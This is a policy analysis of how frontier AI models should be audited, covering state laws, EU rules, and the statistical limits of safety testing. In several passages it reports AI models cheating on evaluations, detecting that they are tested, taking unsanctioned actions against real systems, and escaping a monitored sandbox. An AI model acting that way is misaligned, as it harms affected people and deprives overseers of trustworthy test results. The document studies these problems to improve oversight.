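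Bos is therefore wrong if she means that an auditor would have nothing to follow, but she is right that no generally accepted standard explains how to audit frontier safety in particular. There is no agreement on how many test logs to sample, or when to distrust a result because the model may have recognised the test. The accountants' standards also require criteria that are measurable and reasonably complete, so a careful firm might refuse to give an opinion on a framework that repeatedly uses the word "may". The Illinois wording adds to the uncertainty, because in American usage "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to audits of financial statements. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests an easy remedy, which is for the state's emergency management agency to issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

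### Do standards follow once the law requires an audit?

The NYU centre's main reply to the objection is that the audit requirement will itself prompt people to develop standards, and that the 2028 start leaves time for this. CCIA, however, thinks Illinois should have established that credible auditors existed, and what standards they would apply, before requiring audits. It praised Virginia for directing a state department to study, among other things, whether objective metrics exist and whether the state could license verification organisations.

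Supporters of AI audits often compare the new profession to accountancy, as in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The history of financial auditing is a reasonable test of the two views, and on the whole it supports imposing the duty first. From 1933, American law required companies selling securities to the public to have their accounts certified. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to require auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The accountants' institute did not formally adopt a set of standards under that name until 1948. Federal rules had therefore used the phrase, which opponents found unreasonable in Illinois, for seven years before the profession agreed on what it meant.

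The same history shows the harm that can result when auditors learn what to check only from their failures. In 1938 investigators discovered that managers of the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had not counted the inventory in the warehouses or written to the customers, because accepted practice did not require it. The profession made both steps standard the next year. Investors could survive standards being fixed after a failure, but that is a poor model for audits meant to prevent mass deaths.

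By 1933, American accountants also had state licences, a national institute and official guidance dating from 1917. Several groups now test AI models expertly, but they have no comparable institutions. Britain imposed its audit duty in 1844, before accountants had any chartered body. Shareholders without training often did the audits, Parliament made them optional in 1856, and a general requirement returned only in 1900. An audit duty is likely to produce good standards faster if the law gives somebody the job of writing them, which the Illinois Act does not do.

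Companies have little reason to pay for detailed auditing standards that nobody has to use, so a state that waits for a study in 2027 might find the same lack of standards that led it to wait. A state could reasonably combine the two approaches by setting a firm date for audits and instructing an agency to publish standards a year earlier.

### What California enacted in SB 813

California came close to having a public body set the standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed the bill as it stood on July 1. Under that version, a seven-member commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" for determining whether a system met state law and an "advanced safety standard" for determining whether it went substantially further. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the committee's staff called "super-auditors",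 would have judged systems against the advanced standard.

The California Chamber of Commerce contrasted the seven commissioners with established standards bodies, which convene thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in effect, regulations. Businesses would expect regulations to come with the usual safeguards, including public notice, a chance to comment and court review. TechNet feared conflict with other states mainly over the advanced tier, because a Californian definition of "substantially exceeds" could be technically incompatible with theirs.

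Supporters had a good answer on speed. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical rules written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, whereas a standing commission could update them. It also thought the advanced tier would give careful developers a credible way to show they had done more than the minimum. To address concerns about expertise, the committee's staff suggested that specialised working groups draft the standards. For fairness, they suggested that the commission adopt the standards through the state's normal rulemaking process. With those changes the commission would have been workable, though probably slow.

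Legislators removed it instead. The amendments of August 24 deleted the commission and both tiers, according to the Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter that kept the old title. The text that Newsom signed on September 9, now Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, gives a smaller job to the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must:

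- decide what an auditor has to submit when applying to become an IVO;
- publish criteria for designating IVOs, after considering existing standards;
- write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accurately calls the law a voluntary framework, though its headline could easily suggest compulsory assessments. The enacted text drops the condition that tied SB 813 to AB 1405, the companion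 law that, as CIO Dive reported, creates a registry of AI auditors.

Under the final law, the state approves auditors but largely lets them choose their own standards. An applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent. Two approved IVOs could therefore test the same model for the same danger in different ways and reach different conclusions. This arrangement removes the Chamber's worry about seven overworked commissioners and most of TechNet's worry about a Californian definition of excellence, but it also removes the standing body that supporters wanted for keeping technical standards up to date. The agency's deadline falls on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may get little help from California's criteria.

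The Business Software Alliance welcomed the deletions but still opposed the bill. It objected that an IVO needs no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of its methods. These requirements would be sensible, and the agency can still adopt most of them as criteria. The letter's more serious point is about lawsuits. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, an audit performed under a "standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but not decisive. The law does not specify how a standard becomes "identified", so a judge might have to decide whether a benchmark mentioned in a working group's report qualifies. The alliance wanted the law to state that lacking an audit cannot by itself prove negligence, and legislators could have added this without weakening anything else.

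### Standards work in Europe and at NIST

Trade associations prefer established standards bodies to a state commission. The Business Software Alliance notes that a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission has already published more than 20 AI standards. The European Union has gone furthest in giving such standards legal effect. Under its AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that its high-risk system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard must come from a European standards body, and the European Commission must accept it and cite it in the EU's official journal.

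In Europe, the wait for standards has been long. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, began only in October 2025. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, then due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This is evidence against both sides of the American dispute. The duty prompted a great deal of standards work, as the NYU centre would predict, but the work took so long that the Commission wanted to postpone the duty. The bodies that the Chamber praised for their thoroughness are also too slow for anyone who needs a standard within two years.

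The standards in preparation also deal with high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow it to show compliance. An American drafter would therefore have no finished European technical standard for catastrophic risk to copy.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance that doesn't define what counts as passing. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate. An auditor could report that Alder had a process under every heading and still have no basis for rejecting the quiz. In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous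 capabilities, a task that Manheim and colleagues describe as unfunded. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month, NIST issued a second draft of its voluntary guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. A legislature could make parts of this guidance compulsory, but it would first have to rewrite the advice as requirements that a company could fail to meet.

### How certain the auditor has to be

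Even a precise standard does not determine how thoroughly the auditor must investigate. Accountants therefore distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires extensive evidence, from limited assurance, which rests mainly on enquiries and simple checks. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 have a similar purpose. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation.

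The level of the audit determines how thoroughly the auditor can check whether Alder gave its model the 40 questions before release. At the first level, she might read a summary and a set of results that Alder selected. At the second, she might also inspect raw logs and compare them with internal messages and staff interviews. She would need the fourth level to rule out that Alder had run a harder test, disliked the result and concealed it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the best current capabilities.

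They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding about Alder's May model would expire if the company altered its safeguards in July. Illinois does not require an expiry condition or a particular level, though an expert could often estimate the level from the auditor's account of her methods.

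A drafter could write the second level into law, but the levels are still a research proposal, and a law that merely cited "Level 2" would invite disputes about what it meant. It would be safer to list the evidence an auditor must examine, such as original test records and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. However, more evidence would not make up for a weak standard. Even with perfect access, an auditor who could apply only Alder's framework would have to report that the company had complied. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own metrics and compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with its own promises.

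## What tests of a model can and cannot prove

Even a well-written standard would not help much if Alder, the imaginary developer with the 40-question quiz, had no better test to switch to. Researchers have to settle whether better tests exist, but their answer has legal consequences. According to a summary by Apollo Research (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and a safety margin for possible errors in the assessment. If nobody knows how to meet those requirements, developers cannot tell whether they have complied, and regulators cannot prove a violation.

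Tests are much better at proving that a danger exists than at proving that it does not. One genuine success shows that a model can write working attack code, but a hundred failures show only that it did not do so under the conditions the tester chose. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about whether a system keeps working when conditions change, which is that evidence about how it handles one kind of change does not show how it will handle another.

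### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives two examples of tests that may not be valid in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. A "capture the flag" exercise, where a model must retrieve protected data from a computer network, may measure puzzle-solving more than skill at attacking real systems. Alder's quiz could therefore mislead in either direction. A model that remembers textbooks well could score 40 and be little help in a laboratory, while a model that scored 30 could be good at working out why an experiment had failed.

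The answer key may also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or made no physical sense. If Alder's quiz had the same error rate, about six of its 40 official answers would be wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 34, and Alder would release it without the filter. Biology quizzes may have more accurate keys, but an auditor who only compared the score with the threshold would not detect errors in the key.

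Models can also succeed by cheating. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have an ability that it lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. An online forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to find one benchmark's answers online and decrypt the evaluation data.

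An auditor can catch some of these problems by reading transcripts and having a specialist review the questions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a review cannot detect faults that appear only when the test runs, so someone also has to repeat the important tests.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A tester can fail at this by giving the model too little time to reason, no tools or a clumsy prompt. In November 2026, Google researchers measured the effect of reasoning effort in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models groups of four similar, simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5 per cent on their measure of consistently correct answers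 at high effort and 55.1 per cent at low effort. A tester who chose the low setting to save money would have badly underestimated the model.

An auditor cannot apply a standard correction for the effect of low effort, because it varies too much between models. Across all tasks, switching to low effort lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 2.5 percentage points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 18 to 20.

What a model can do also depends on its tools. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary, notes that agents equipped with tools such as search or code execution are becoming more useful for biological design. Alder's quiz allowed neither tool. A determined user may also have months to find the right approach, while an outside tester has a few weeks.

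A developer could reasonably object that testing a model with unlimited time and no safeguards measures something no customer can buy. Testers can address this by reporting results both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards still matter because someone who stole the model could remove them. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, Alder could add a safety margin and switch on its filter at 30 correct answers, though someone would still have to justify that number.

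### Results that change from run to run

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure this. It has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. Every model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

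The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure of consistency. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency.

Part of this gap arises because succeeding 16 times in a row is harder than succeeding once. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. These results are good evidence that a single-try score can hide large differences in reliability, but they are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that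 at least one model had got wrong.

The same problem affects tests of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no such actions in one run and a 31 per cent chance of seeing none in five. Where a law calls for developers to record tests so that others can repeat them, as New York's does, a second tester should therefore be expected to find a similar rate of failure, not identical results.

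### What a clean record leaves possible

Nine failures in 43 runs is a high rate. The worst failures should be much rarer, and a tester may see none. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because any higher value would make that result even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

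After 3,000 test runs without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day |
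| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. But 3,000 runs are too few to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 uses. A developer might manage 3 million runs of a short chatbot exchange, but not of a task that takes an agent hours.

The formula also assumes that each run adds new information. A tester who runs 30 prompts 100 times each has 3,000 runs but has tried only 30 situations. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they failed on all six attempts. In the extreme case, where each prompt always gives the same result, the 3,000 runs would provide no more information than 30, and the upper bound would be about 10 per cent.

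The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations are in a language missing from the test, and the safeguard fails in half of them. The model would fail 5,000 times a day, five times the supposed maximum, and another 3,000 clean runs in English would not reveal these failures. Criminals make the problem worse because they look for inputs that defeat the safeguard and reuse them.

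Anthropic's own records show how much a measured incident rate depends on which trials are counted. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company described searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester doing 3,000 runs would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing none. A fourth case was in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million. This lower rate is hardly reassuring, because a model without internet access cannot break into other organisations' systems, and the first stage of the scan found possible signs of such access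 in only 9.2 million of the transcripts.

Testing alone therefore cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. An auditor also has to ask what would happen after a failure, for example whether a monitor would detect it and whether staff could stop the model in time.

### Models that suspect a test

The calculation fails if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people who know they are being watched may change their behaviour. A model could behave well during the evaluation and badly afterwards, and repeating the test would only add to the false confidence.

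Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

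The 96 per cent figure needs careful reading because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. The model was also in fact being tested, so an auditor would want to know how often it suspects a test during real work. A model that suspects a test everywhere has less opportunity to behave well only when tested.

Anthropic's own audit of the same model, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test shaped the audited model's behaviour. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that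 Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the safety results for the effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Evaluators already disagree about what such results mean. The news site XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that AISI and Anthropic differed over why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5. Training could have improved them, or they could have recognised the evaluation. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

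Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the setting is simulated. This is sound advice, since a model that justifies an attack with a bad argument in a test may do the same in real use.

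More realistic tests would help, but they can cause real harm. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and some agents used it against real systems. AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced. White-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internal workings, is a partial remedy because it may reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even if it never writes this down. Testers will probably need this access more often as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it out. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes.

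### Whether the law should require tests anyway

TechNet and other opponents of compulsory audits say that the methods are too immature. This argument is strongest against a law with a numerical pass mark. If a statute allowed one dangerous answer in 10 million, an auditor would need 30 million realistic test runs without a dangerous answer to confirm that a model met the standard, and would still have to rule out that the model had recognised the test.

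The argument is weaker against a law that requires tests without treating a good result as proof of safety. Waiting may not produce better tests either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better measurement tools. A legal duty could prompt companies to pay for these tools, as it could with auditing standards.

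Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same weaknesses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that evaluations that measure what assessors want are "notoriously difficult" to construct, but argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. The choices described above support this view, because a developer that tests its own model picks the questions, the reasoning effort, the number of runs and the transcripts to leave out. Staff under pressure to release the model could get a reassuring result without writing anything false. Outsiders would make those choices with less reason to favour the company, although their tests would still be imperfect.

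A third group wants auditors to examine procedures as well as scores. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "holistic review", in which an assessor traces the developer's reasoning from its evidence to its claim that a model is safe. This would catch a developer that relied on a quiz to claim that its model could not help with a weapon. Auditors could also ask who wrote and checked the test software. The IAPS policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those same models, so a misaligned model could in principle sabotage its own test.

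The best course for a drafter is to give dangerous and clean test results different legal weight. One dangerous result should be enough to trigger a safeguard, because it proves that the danger is real. A clean result should count as one piece of evidence, and the developer should also have to show what it would do if the result were wrong.

### What a report on a test should contain

Readers can judge a clean result only if they know how the tester obtained it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of facts to publish with every evaluation. Testers would justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They would also report on six subjects, which would look like this for a test of Alder's model:

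| Subject | What the tester would report |
| --- | --- |
| Who tested | Expertise in biology and in AI, and previous work |
| What they tested | The exact version of the model, the risk in question, and the changes that would make the result out of date |
| How | The questions, the scoring, and why a score says anything about weapons |
| Access and resources | Whether safeguards were on, what the tester could see, and how much time, money and computing she had |
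| Integrity | How the tester got the job, who paid and any conflicts of interest |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can ask for a correction |

The researchers used this template to score 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025. Only seven described the resources available to the testers, three gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and none stated when its results would expire. Of the 21 laws and company policies the researchers examined, only eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the process, and only two for disclosures about access and resources. The scores measure how complete each report is, so a report with a low score may still describe an excellent test.

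Some evaluators now disclose much more, which helps readers decide how much weight their reviews deserve. METR (2026) began its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 by stating that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. It dated its observations to September 23, more than six weeks before publication, and said they were based on some information from Anthropic and on API access, which lets a tester query a model remotely. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication but had made no redactions, and that they had relied entirely on the company's own report.

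An audit card for a test should also specify what each percentage is a percentage of. In one experiment, AISI told the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网, the model succeeded in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, but it refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 per cent of them. The 45 per cent figure measures how capable the model is when it tries, while the 16 per cent figure measures how often it escaped when told to. A company could quote whichever figure suited it unless the rules required both.

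The Illinois clause already requires auditors to disclose their methods, the information they reviewed and their conflicts of interest. A legislature could add to these the model version, the reasoning effort, the number and variety of runs, the treatment of refusals and any evidence that the model suspected a test. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time that small testing groups may not have, and that readers cannot easily check whether a disclosure is true. Keeping the compulsory list short would limit the burden, and an auditor who compared the disclosures with the original test logs could find at least some false entries.

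## Deciding who carries out the audit

An auditor's employer and how soon she sees a test log partly determine whether she notices a false entry in it. A law can let the developer check its own systems, make the developer hire a private auditor, require that auditor to hold a state licence, give the job to a government institute, or station evaluators inside the company. Illinois chose to make developers hire an auditor. The European Union relies on providers to check most high-risk systems themselves. In late 2026, legislators in Washington and California proposed stationing evaluators inside the largest developers.

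### Five possible auditors

Suppose a model at Alder, the imaginary developer, escapes its test environment on March 3, two months before release. An engineer records the escape in an internal log and patches the hole. Alder's safety staff can read the log that afternoon, though some of their colleagues would like to call the escape a glitch. A private auditor on an annual visit might read the entry the following winter, if it is in her sample. Licensing her would not make her any quicker, but she could lose her licence if she ignored what she found. A government institute that receives the model in April would test the patched version and would learn of the escape only if Alder mentioned it. An evaluator stationed at Alder with the same access as staff could question the engineer by March 5.

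| Who audits | Competence | Speed | Independence | Security | Who favours it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Knows the model best | Immediate | None | Nobody new sees secrets | Business Roundtable in 2023; the EU for most high-risk uses |
| A private auditor it hires | Varies; few firms have experience | Weeks or months to arrange | The developer can replace it | Depends on the contract | Illinois; OpenAI, for checking disclosures |
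| A state-licensed body | The licence sets a minimum | Slow to start, then similar to a hired auditor | Can lose its licence, but the developer may still choose it | The licence can set rules | Sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft |
| A government institute | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks; must compete for staff | Depends on its queue | No commercial tie, but open to political pressure | Cleared staff and secure premises | Sponsors of the MONITOR Act; OpenAI, for technical tests |
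| Stationed evaluators | Learn how the company really works | Days | May grow too close to the staff | Secrets can stay on company machines | Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act and California's ASSURE Act |

The best argument for leaving audits to developers is their expertise. Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act but concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies building the models. It predicts that a legal duty would draw engineers and security researchers into outside firms. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, to be used "where appropriate". That is a reasonable description of good practice, but a law with the same condition would let the company decide when to allow an outside assessment.

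Licensing auditors affects who may do an audit more than how they do it, and a licensing system takes time to set up. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that California's registry of AI auditors does not have to be fully running until January 1, 2029, a year after Illinois developers must start hiring auditors.

Government auditors have a security advantage, but it is easy to exaggerate. Officials can hold security clearances and know things about biological weapons that no private firm is allowed to see. Yet Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real organisations during tests at AISI, the British government's institute. Every outsider who handles an unprotected model also gives thieves another target, whether that person works for a government or a private firm.

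### How other dangerous industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine regimes, most of them American. The regimes include aircraft certification, cybersecurity in nuclear plants, the approval of medical software and audits of public companies' accounts. The paper divides each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses only the auditors.

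The researchers then scored each industry on criticality, a measure that combines the uncertainty of the risks, the potential harm to outsiders, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. They suggest that independence is worth some loss of efficiency when the stakes are high, and that a concentrated market needs few enough audits for a public body to handle.

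Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing AI models for critical risks, especially when the tests require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit company governance and security, and run simpler tests that don't need such access. At Alder, a private firm would check whether staff gave the model the pathogen quiz, while a public institute would run a proper weapons test with the safeguards off. The researchers estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

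The evidence for this advice is weaker than the comparison with nuclear power might suggest. The researchers studied only nine cases, which can show a pattern but not its cause. They did not measure whether any of the regimes worked, but assumed that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. They also used rough proxies for the scores, measuring uncertainty about risk by the length of ISO standards and the share still being written, and the scarcity of auditors' skills by salaries.

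Formal responsibility can differ from practice, too. Aviation is one of the most public regimes in the study, but the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees, acting on its behalf, do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The study is therefore a better guide to what governments have usually done than to what they should do. The researchers also called the criticality of advanced AI unclear in 2024, so a reader who thinks it is low could use their reasoning to argue for private auditors.

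### The EU lets most providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems different routes through conformity assessment. Some involve a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and border control | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
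| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on these dates, a delay of 16 months for the listed uses and a year for regulated products.

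The firm that sells the imaginary hiring tool would take the first route. It would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compare its technical documentation with the rules on data, logging, accuracy and human oversight, and confirm that it designed the tool and monitors it as the documents describe. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. No outsider has to look at the tool before an employer uses it. National authorities can demand the documents later, and the firm must keep them for ten years. If it substantially modifies the tool, it has to repeat the assessment.

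According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" largely because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and software that ranks job applicants poses different risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law.

Self-assessment in Europe has some value because the firm judges itself against requirements it did not write. Illinois instead uses an outside auditor, who checks a developer largely against the developer's own framework. In Europe, a seller could ignore a bad result and put a biased hiring tool on the market. A weak safety rule could stay in place in Illinois because the auditor has no authority to criticise it. A law could require outside auditors to check firms against requirements the firms did not write, but this would cost more than either approach, and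 the cost would burden small software sellers most.

### The outside-evaluation clause in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them. The preamble adds that developers may do so, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, and its drafters had to decide how much external testing to ask for on the basis of that wording.

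The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, called for independent experts to assess risks and safeguards both before and after release, but left much of the detail open. The third draft, in March 2025, would have committed developers, with some exceptions, to obtaining an independent external assessment of systemic risk before putting a model on the market.

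The third draft asked for outside assessments of risk, which included evaluations of the model. The final text of July 2025 requires outsiders to do only the evaluations. An outsider would have to test whether Alder's model helps with pathogens, but would not have to judge whether Alder's filters, monitoring and security together make the release safe.

The final text has two exceptions. Under one, a developer does not need an outside evaluator if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, the new model must raise no new kind of risk, score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known feature that would make it more dangerous. A model more capable than existing ones should not qualify, so the exception mostly applies to smaller or later models.

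The other exception applies if a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception makes sense in a field with few evaluators, but it is the easier of the two to abuse, because a developer that offers poor terms may get no suitable applicants.

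CCIA's European office objected to the external assessments as burdensome, and industry critics argued that the code was turning an option in the Act into a duty. Their legal point was fair, since the Act's preamble mentions internal testing as an alternative. But the code is voluntary, and a developer that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, can try to show compliance another way. Civil-society groups, by contrast, wanted a firmer duty with fewer exceptions. The final text also leaves their concern about access unresolved. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

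Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has obtained from the developer is insufficient. A developer that claims it could find no evaluator therefore runs some risk that the Commission will arrange an evaluation.

### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed combining self-assessment with an outside review. The duties would apply to developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, if those developers also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the Illinois Act, so it would cover many models that the Act does not.

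The developer would first test its own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least every six months, it would publish a risk report covering the models it sells to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would also have to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment, whereas Illinois gave its developers until 2028.

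The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards (the documents that describe each new model), access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. She would make her own assessment of the four risks and publish a review that covered:

- whether the risk report contained enough information and reasoned rigorously;
- whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered;
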